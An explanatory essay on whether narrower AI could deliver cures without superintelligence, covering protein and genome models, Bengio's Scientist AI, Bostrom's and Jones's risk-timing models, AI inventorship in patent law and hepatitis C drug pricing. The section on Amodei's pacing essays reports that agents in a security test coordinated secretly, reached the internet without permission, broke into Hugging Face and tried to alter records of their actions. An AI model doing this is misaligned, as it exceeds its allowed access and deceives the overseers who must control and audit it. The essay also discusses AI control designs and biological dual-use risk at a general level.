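Many critics of the race to superintelligence want AI to help cure diseases but think more limited systems could do it, though they differ on what the limits should be. A specialised model such as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and can do almost nothing else. A general model such as Claude can do many jobs, but people could keep it as a tool and make the important decisions themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes a "Scientist AI" that could become extremely intelligent but would only explain and predict. If any of these systems could deliver the cures, the cures would not be a reason to build superintelligence.

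### What AlphaFold needed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins from the order of their amino acids, often about as accurately as a measurement.

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate how each pair of amino acids is positioned relative to each other. It adjusts these estimates until they are consistent with one another, since the distances between any three points have to form a triangle.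 It then places the atoms in space, runs the result through the network again to refine it, and gives a confidence score for each part of the protein.

DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. The goal was precise, because predicted atom positions could be checked against measured ones. Since 1994, a regular contest had tested such programs on structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so nobody could win by memorising answers. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, thousands of times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The laboratory work behind the data cost far more than the training, about $17 billion at a common estimate of roughly $100,000 per structure.

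Few medical problems have both a precise goal and that much data. Nobody has an archive of 170,000 proven answers about which protein to block in which disease. Larger models may not make up for the missing data. *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that bigger models of protein sequences don't consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones, and expects more progress from new types of data.

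Genome models partly avoid the shortage of proven answers by learning from raw DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion DNA letters from many kinds of organism. Like a language model, it learns which letter is likely to come next and can then write new sequences. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times reports that they tested about 300 designs, and 16 became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

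Genome models are less direct guides to disease, though, because a likely sequence isn't necessarily a healthy one. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes a study of Alzheimer's patients in which the model's scores for variants near the APOE gene reflected how much each might contribute to the risk. That could help doctors identify people at risk, but it isn't a treatment. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a benchmark in which specialised models predicted gene activity better than general DNA models did, though extra training might close the gap.

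Specialised software already has the best record in human trials, since people used it to design both zasocitinib and rentosertib.

### The case for tools

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues for AI tools. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy, because such a system could replace people and escape their control. He thinks people can probably manage a system that lacks one of the three, so he would accept, with care, a very capable general model that only answers questions. He would cap the compute for training any model, initially at 10²⁷ operations, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

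He argues that medicine already has brilliant scientists, who would achieve far more with powerful tools. He concedes that curing every disease would take longer this way, and that the delay is a real drawback.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble acknowledges that AI tools may bring great gains in health, and the prohibition would not cover today's general models.

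Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Other signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. It has since published totals of 71,390 and 134,015 on its website without explaining the difference.

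People could sign the statement without believing that tools are enough. In the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary" and wants tools that cure diseases instead. In the same release, Bengio talks about how to advance towards superintelligence safely. Both support the ban, but they disagree about whether we will eventually want superintelligence.

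### General models against specialised ones

The main argument for general AI is that developing a drug involves many different tasks, and a problem at one stage may require a change at another. AlphaFold, for example, can help with the molecule but can't plan a clinical trial. Anthropic told Hindustan Times that it wants AI to take a growing part in all of these tasks.

General models are also becoming surprisingly good at specialised work. The best direct comparison concerns protein variants, versions of a protein with small changes in their amino acids. Predicting which variants still work helps researchers interpret patients' mutations and improve proteins used as medicines. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) describes a benchmark, PG-LLM, that gave 13 general models a protein's sequence,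 a description of a laboratory test and a list of variants to rank. Across 276 tasks, the best general model beat most specialised predictors that worked from the sequence alone, but lost to the leading specialist.

The general models had no tools in this test. In real research, a general model could run the leading specialist's program, so its lower score might not matter much.

Mungall and Joachimiak's experiments suggest that newer models use the sequence itself rather than just recognising the protein. The researchers altered a single amino acid that an enzyme needs for its chemistry, then asked the models whether the enzyme would work. Claude Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 such enzymes as active, but classified all 58 as active when the researchers made the same kind of change at a position with no known function. However, all four models in the study misclassified two plant proteins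 whose database names suggest they are inactive, although a laboratory test had found activity in both. The models expressed as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) makes a stronger claim for generality, reporting that a very large general model scored 72.7 at predicting enzyme function, while a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data scored 19.8. But the general model's developers ran the comparison, and they had rewritten the data in more fluent language for their own model. The specialised model was also a weak baseline, since it scored only 2.6 on another task.

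Predicting a protein's full structure still takes specialised AI. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a small general model this ability by attaching a module that other researchers had already trained to predict how proteins fold. Training the model to use this module lowered its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%.

General models increasingly operate the specialised ones. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 designed proteins for Anthropic by researching each target and then writing 200 specifications for design programs to follow. This combines broad knowledge with a specialist's accuracy, but the general model can use the tools badly. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) found that in 24% of runs, agents cut the number of refinement steps from the design programs' defaults of 200 to 500 down to 20 to 100,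 giving up quality for speed. A general model also uses more compute. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), no method was best on every problem, and the specialised models used negligible compute by comparison.

The evidence therefore favours having a general model choose and run specialised programs. None of these general models is a superintelligence, so their success shows that breadth is useful in drug research but doesn't show whether the field needs AI that outthinks every human.

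### An AI that explains but doesn't act

AI tools become less reassuring as they become more capable, because a general model that can plan a year of research could also pursue a plan of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part system intended to separate that ability from the risk. One part produces many theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

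Such a system could help people choose experiments by calculating how much each one would be expected to reduce their uncertainty:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories of Alzheimer's are equally likely. In one, a certain protein causes the disease, and in the other it is a harmless by-product. The uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as in a coin toss. Measuring the protein in more patients would not reduce the uncertainty if both theories predict high levels. Now suppose a trial of a drug that blocks the protein has an 80% chance of success under the first theory and 20% under the second. Either result would make one theory 80% likely, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The trial gains 0.28 bits, so the AI should recommend it. People would then have to run the trial, which might take years.

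Bengio and colleagues hope to keep the system free of goals by training it only to explain a fixed set of data. It would learn to distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so it could study human motives without copying them. Training would never reward it for its answers' effects on the world, and it would keep no memory between questions.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build this design, sets out a mathematical argument for it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper argues that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a system with dangerous hidden goals, because causing serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and the training penalises dishonesty. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. It also says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents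 that someone builds on top of the system. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could easily build such an agent by feeding the system's answers and new observations back into the next question.

Scientist AI may not be a cheaper route to cures either. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at the scale of today's leading models. If he succeeds, cures could still justify very large training runs, but for a different kind of AI. He and his colleagues think, though, that models specialised in one field may be enough for most research for now.

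### What would be lost without superintelligence

The narrower routes look most promising for diseases where scientists already know what to target, including many infections and disorders caused by a single faulty gene. Specialised models can design the molecules, and general models under human direction can do much of the analysis and paperwork. The narrower routes look less promising for Alzheimer's and other diseases whose causes are unclear, where a cure may depend on a new idea. A Scientist AI could help by comparing theories, but nobody has built one that does this at the level of a leading researcher.

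Keeping people in charge might add little time to the development of a single drug. By Narasimhan's figures, a fully autonomous system that removed every delay except the biological ones would cut the time a drug takes from 12 years to 7.2. If tools that kept people in charge removed three quarters of the non-biological delays, which is only a guess, the drug would take 8.4 years, 1.2 years longer than with the autonomous system.

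Amodei's tenfold speed-up in producing drugs and ideas, however, relies on millions of copies of an AI that does the biologist's whole job. If the same number of scientists used a tool to direct ten times as many projects, they could spend only a tenth as much time on each, and might approve plans they had barely read. So a tool could come close to the speed Amodei promises, but only if people gave up much of the control that made it a tool. Companies will be tempted to do this. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that there is "irresistible" pressure to automate work and cut costs.

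New physics would depend more on general AI than cures would. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from thousands of agents working with far more autonomy than Aguirre's tools would have. But a collider to test a new theory would take just as long to build whether narrow or general AI proposed the theory.

### Are narrow biological models safer?

A model that only predicts DNA or protein sequences is very unlikely to deceive its developers or resist being switched off, because it has no plans and can't act. The danger is that the same ability that produced viruses to kill bacteria could help someone design a toxin or a virus that infects people. Making a model narrower does not remove this dual-use risk.

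Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. This makes the model worse at designing such viruses, but researchers have shown that further training on viral genomes can restore some of that ability. The developers can't prevent this because anyone can download the model. The Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads across the model's versions. The company that runs a general model such as Claude can at least monitor how people use it, refuse dangerous requests and restrict access.

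An attacker using a narrow model must know what to ask for and how to make the result in a laboratory, whereas a general model can explain those steps to a beginner. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A general agent operating specialised design programs may be the most worrying combination, and it is also the one that works best for medicine.

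Aguirre's limit on compute would not stop the misuse of narrow models. Training Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, hundreds of times fewer than his cap allows. He therefore suggests stricter scrutiny for especially risky uses, such as an expert virology model, even if it is narrow and passive.

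## Do earlier cures justify the risk of building superintelligence soon?

If narrower AI would deliver the cures more slowly than superintelligence, people will die waiting for them. About 62 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 31 million preventable deaths. This argument from delay holds even if the cures come ten years after superintelligence, because building superintelligence a year later would also delay the cures by a year.

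The counterargument is that superintelligence might kill everyone. A system far more capable than people could pursue goals its developers never intended, and it might be impossible to stop. If researchers could use an extra year to make this less likely, the delay would save lives, though some people would also die waiting for cures.

### When a year's delay pays for itself

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. A one-year delay breaks even when

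cut in the chance of extinction = 31 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

If the chance of extinction is 10%, a year of safety work has to bring it down to 9.6% to save as many present lives as the delay loses. If the chance is 1%, the work has to remove more than a third of it. If it is below 0.4%, a year's delay would lose more present lives than it could save. Nobody can measure the risk this precisely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think extinction is almost certain, while other researchers think the danger is negligible, so people can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree completely about what to do.

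The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although most people who die of disease are old. If a cure gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point would fall to about 0.1 percentage points. If the cures also stopped ageing, the old would have as much to gain as the young, and the break-even point would go back up to 0.4.

A delay is also easier to justify if the cures are uncertain. If superintelligence has only an even chance of delivering them, a delay needs to cut the risk by just 0.2 percentage points. Slowing AI for a year might also delay medicine by less than a year, because existing models could still design drugs and trials would take as long as ever.

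The answer depends most on whether future generations are counted. Suppose another 100 billion people will be born if humanity survives, roughly as many as have ever lived. If they are counted, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points.

Building superintelligence soon could also cause harms short of extinction. Chan and colleagues think that very rapid AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also bring biological attacks sooner. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient, so a world that gets both sooner may be worse off for a time. But delay also prolongs our exposure to wars and pandemics that a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent.

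### Bostrom's risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument from delay. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which some critics use.

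In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never do. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, only about one person in 1,400 would die each year, and people could expect to live for about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

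which is true for any x below about 97%. This result depends on ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy, in years, is

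t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom's death rates give these waits:

| Risk of extinction today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

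The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. A short wait is enough if safety work is fast, but when safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. If the risk of extinction is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

Some of these waits are short because of the way Bostrom simplifies death rates. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. In reality, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, because most people are at ages when few die. More than three times as many people therefore die during a year's delay in the model as would in reality. With the real death rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. That is slightly too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it is much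 closer to the truth than eight months.

Bostrom refines the model in several ways. He counts each extra year of life for less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. This lengthens the waits. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens them, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch.

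His practical advice assumes that the pace of safety research changes over time. He expects researchers to learn most once they can test the dangerous system itself. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months, then slow down after a year or so. In many cases the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly but wait a few months or years before fully deploying it, or as he puts it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on how the tests go.

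He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, partly because a pause could go wrong. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when the pause ended.

Bostrom also accepts that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence would make a longer wait worthwhile. He calculates that if age-related decline slowed by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years with no more risk of death than they now face in under ten. So if narrower AI can slow ageing, it saves lives directly and also strengthens the case for being careful about superintelligence.

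### What Bostrom's critics say he left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people to care about them. Bostrom answered similar complaints on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that he doesn't endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics and so is worth working out.

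That is a reasonable aim for a philosophy paper, but even a little concern for future people changes the answer a lot. One commenter reworked the model to assume that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

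People alive today also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented that Bostrom's comparison with surgery ignores the patient's wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Häggström suspects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Others in the discussion doubted that people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and slow action on climate change. But people can care less about future generations than about their own families and still care about human extinction.

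Several commenters objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since a small group might use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The simplest model also uses only averages. A launch that killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would pass its test, because the average would be 42 years, more than the 40 people could otherwise expect. Bostrom answers that this model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. The same launch would fail in his later models, where extra years count for less.

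### Why longer lives justify more risk in Jones's model

Charles Jones, the economist behind the "weak links" argument, studied the same choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal in 2024. In the working paper, he asks how large a one-off chance of extinction society should accept in return for what AI could provide.

The answer depends on how much people value extra money as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and nobody can get past it however rich they become. Jones supposes that AI raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year, and then that it also halves the death rate:

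| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth overnight would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because people are already fairly close to the most wellbeing that wealth can provide. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Extinction and disease both take away years of life, so a lower death rate can directly offset the risk of extinction.

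Leaving out economic growth makes this easier to see. In Jones's model, the value of the future is then proportional to 1/(d + m), where m is the annual death rate and d is the rate at which society discounts the future, minus the birth rate. Jones sets d at 1%, and AI lowers m from 1% to 0.5%. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (1% + 0.5%) / (1% + 1%) = 25%.

So longer lives account for most of the 29% in the table.

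In this model, caring more about the future can make people less cautious about extinction, though it usually makes them more so. If d falls to −0.45%, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05/0.55, or about 91%, because many later generations would also live longer. Jones finds a similar figure in the full model.

These large numbers come from the assumption that AI would halve the death rate, which Jones doesn't try to prove. In his model, that means raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which would take far more than a cure for cancer. If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, the formula with d at 1% would give an acceptable risk of 5%.

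Jones's model also leaves out the option of waiting. He acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't go any lower. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing was the best choice in some cases.

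*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* notes another limitation, which is that society has to decide collectively, as if one planner were adding up everyone's wellbeing. To that planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, even though humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people but not from extinction. Jones recognises that many people see extinction as worse, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

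### An extra year or two

Amodei, who made the best-known forecast about cures, now says AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he also repeats his forecast and says he feels the urgency personally, having survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

He changed his mind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, because AI had begun to help build its own successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 of these agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security test, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging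 Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then getting companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally coordinating with other governments. Companies could keep training models in the meantime.

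On the break-even figures, a two-year delay would lead to 62 million more deaths and would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for them. If that chance were 5%, safety researchers would need to remove about 15% of it in two years. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high, and agrees with Amodei about what the extra time could achieve, should therefore support the delay, even if they want cures quickly and count only people alive today. But the case for delay depends on how much researchers could reduce the risk in two years, and there is little evidence about that.

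In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This is a good reason not to treat any number in these models as fixed. A 20% risk under careless developers might be much smaller under careful ones.

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026) responds to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. He thinks the risk would become very small only after many years of slower development. Since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than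 that, he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 310 million deaths, and it would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 3.8 percentage points to make up for those deaths. The delay could still be justified if Lifland is right about the danger.

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. President Trump rejected even the milder slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

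Fear of losing a race and the argument from delay are separate objections to a slowdown, and they are hard to combine. If China would build superintelligence anyway, an American slowdown might do little to prevent a catastrophe, but it also wouldn't delay the cures by much, as long as China shared them. A slowdown would cause the most deaths from delayed cures if it slowed development everywhere, but it would also give safety researchers the most time.

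### Who could agree to the risk?

A patient who needs a dangerous operation can refuse it and keep whatever time they have left. Nobody could refuse the risk from superintelligence this way, because a catastrophe would kill those who objected along with those who agreed. Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, but accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He instead asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

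No existing institution could hold such a vote, and a majority might not settle the matter, because people's interests differ. Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, because a 20% chance of 25 years is worth five years on average. A child with 70 years left should accept no more than about 22%. Older voters could therefore outvote the young, who have far more to lose, and small children and future generations could not vote at all. Some adults would also oppose the aim itself, since many people, for religious or other reasons, don't want to live for centuries.

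For now, the decision lies mostly with a few executives and officials. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom adds that some people have personal reasons to hurry, such as profit, influence or glory. Better safety techniques might not solve this problem, because a developer who would tolerate a 10% risk could respond to a safer design by launching it sooner.

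## Who would own the discoveries, and who would get the treatments?

People who accept the risks of superintelligence for the sake of a cure presumably expect to get it. Whether they get it depends on who owns the cure and what the owner charges. In medicine, ownership usually means a patent, and patent law assumes that the inventor is human.

### Can a machine be an inventor?

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for two American patents and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The patent office refused the applications, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because American law defines an inventor as an "individual", which means a human being, according to Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Inside Global Tech (2022) notes that the judges did not decide whether an AI can contribute to an invention that also has a human inventor.

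A company can easily avoid Thaler's mistake by naming one of its scientists as the inventor, but it's harder to establish that the scientist did enough to qualify. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) requires a person to have conceived the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan isn't enough. The office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, that can supply ideas without becoming an inventor.

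It is unclear how this applies to the proteins in Anthropic's binder study, where Claude made every design decision. Before Claude finished, Anthropic's staff had a goal and a plan but no particular protein in mind. On a strict reading, no human conceived the proteins, so nobody could patent them. On a looser reading, a scientist who studied one of Claude's sequences and knew how to make it could count as its inventor, because the scientist would then have the complete idea and inventors may take ideas from elsewhere.

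The guidance replaced a 2024 version that asked whether a person had made a significant contribution. The new test could be harder to meet for someone working alone with an AI, who must now have conceived the whole invention. In practice it may be easier. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) write that the law hasn't changed, but that the office's new director wants examiners to interpret it more flexibly. The office also generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Serious challenges to inventorship will probably come in court, when a competitor tries to overturn the patent on a valuable drug and demands the AI's transcripts, which would show what the scientist asked for and what the AI came up with.

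The European, British and Chinese patent offices also require a human inventor, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). South Africa, which doesn't examine applications in depth, granted a patent in 2021 that named the AI system DABUS as the inventor.

Europe differs mainly in how it treats patents whose named inventor did very little. The European Patent Office doesn't check whether the named inventor is the right one. When it rejected DABUS, its appeal board remarked that it knew of no case law stopping the user or owner of such a machine from naming himself. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court let Thaler do that, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. In most of Europe, only someone with a better claim to an invention can challenge a patent for naming the wrong inventor, whereas in the United States a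 competitor can. A patent on a drug invented by a machine is therefore probably safer in Europe.

The AI labs mostly leave ownership to their customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms give the customer whatever rights the lab has in the model's output. But if no human conceived the invention, the lab has no patent right to pass on. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output. If two drugmakers asked the same model for a molecule to block a particular protein and got the same answer, the patent would normally go to whichever applied first.

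### Inventions in bulk

Patents are meant for inventions that would not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argued in 2019 that once researchers routinely use inventive machines, patent offices should ask what would be obvious to someone using one. By that standard, a protein that any laboratory could get from Claude in two days might not qualify for a patent.

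AI could also overwhelm the patent system with applications. Filing one for each of the 35,000 antibody designs that Claude generated for Divergence Labs would add about 6% to the roughly 600,000 that the US patent office receives in a year. A company might instead try to claim a whole family of molecules at once, but the US Supreme Court has made that harder. In 2023 it rejected Amgen's claim to every antibody that blocks a certain cholesterol-related protein in a certain way, because Amgen had described only 26 examples and left others to find the rest by trial and error. A company whose AI could list thousands of working examples might get around that limit.

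An activist who opposes drug patents could use AI to design millions of molecules and publish them, along with a way to make each one. The molecules would then no longer count as new, so nobody could patent them. The danger is that nobody would pay for trials of these drugs, because competitors could copy them as soon as they were approved.

Drug developers have another form of protection, which doesn't require an inventor. After the FDA approves a new drug, it makes other companies wait before they can sell copies that rely on the original trials. The wait is generally five years for a conventional pill and 12 years for a biological drug such as an antibody. A drug for a rare disease is protected for seven years from competition by the same drug for the same disease. The imaginary cancer drug from earlier had 11 years of patent protection left when it went on sale, so if it were an antibody,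 losing the patent might cost its owner little. A rival could still run its own trials, but that would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments could therefore refuse patents on machine-designed antibodies without ending investment in them, though investment in pills would suffer more.

### The cure for hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly destroys the liver. Pills can cure more than 95% of patients in eight to 12 weeks, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $100m to boost hepatitis C cure rates*. The American drugmaker Gilead launched the most important of them, sofosbuvir, in December 2013 at $84,000 for a 12-week course, or $1,000 a pill. The following year, researchers estimated that a course could be made for $68 to $136.

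About three million Americans had hepatitis C. Treating them all at the launch price would have cost $252 billion, when Americans spent roughly $300 billion on all retail prescription drugs in 2014. Insurers therefore rationed sofosbuvir. Researchers found the rules of 42 state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes. About three quarters paid for the drug only when a patient's liver was already badly scarred, and half required a period without drugs or alcohol. A Senate investigation found that Medicaid spent more than $1 billion on the drug in 2014 to treat fewer than 2.4% of its hepatitis C patients.

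Other buyers paid far less, for several reasons:

| Buyer | Approximate price of a course | What brought the price down |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | $84,000 | Nothing yet |
| United States, 2017 | $26,400 | A rival treatment from AbbVie |
| Australia, from 2016 | $7,400 | A fixed fee for unlimited treatment |
| Egypt, 2014 | $900 | A discount from Gilead |
| Egypt, 2018–19 | $45 | Generic copies made locally |

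In 2014 Gilead also licensed seven Indian manufacturers to sell cheap copies in 91 developing countries, in return for a royalty. The licences left out middle-income countries such as Brazil and China, where Gilead could hope to charge more.

Australia agreed to pay about A$1 billion over five years for as many courses as its patients needed. The fixed fee removed the reason to ration, because treating one more patient added nothing to the drug bill. The average price in the table is based on Suerie Moon and Elise Erickson's estimate that the deal would treat about 104,000 people. If fewer people were treated, the average price would be higher, so the government had good reason to find patients.

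Finding the people who need a cure can take a lot of work. Egypt tested nearly 50 million people for hepatitis C in about seven months. Finding each infected person cost about $85, almost twice as much as the drugs to cure them.

Louisiana made a fixed-fee deal in 2019 to treat hepatitis C in its Medicaid patients and prisoners. It hoped to treat about 31,000 people by 2024 but fell well short, partly because the pandemic disrupted testing. Nationwide, only 34% of people diagnosed with hepatitis C between 2013 and 2022 were cured or cleared the virus, according to Granted AI's *A $100 Million Bet That the Discovery Was Never the Problem*. The share ranged from 10% in West Virginia to 51% in Connecticut. The federal target for 2030 is 80%.

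Cheaper discovery would have helped with some of this. Gilead's discounts roughly doubled after AbbVie launched its first rival treatment in December 2014, because insurers could threaten to switch. If AI brings rival drugs to market sooner, prices should fall sooner.

But cheaper discovery would not have made Gilead charge less while it had no competitors. A company with a patent charges what buyers will pay, regardless of how much the molecule cost to discover. Cheaper discovery also would not have led to testing for people who didn't know they were infected, or to follow-up for patients who had no regular doctor. AI can help with follow-up by searching medical records for patients who were diagnosed but never treated.

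### What the AI labs have offered

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is paying for such a search. In August 2026 it gave $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, an American network of health organisations, to use AI to find hepatitis C patients who have dropped out of care and help staff treat them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*, the aim is to at least double cure rates in eight states and localities within two years. Louisiana is among the first four states.

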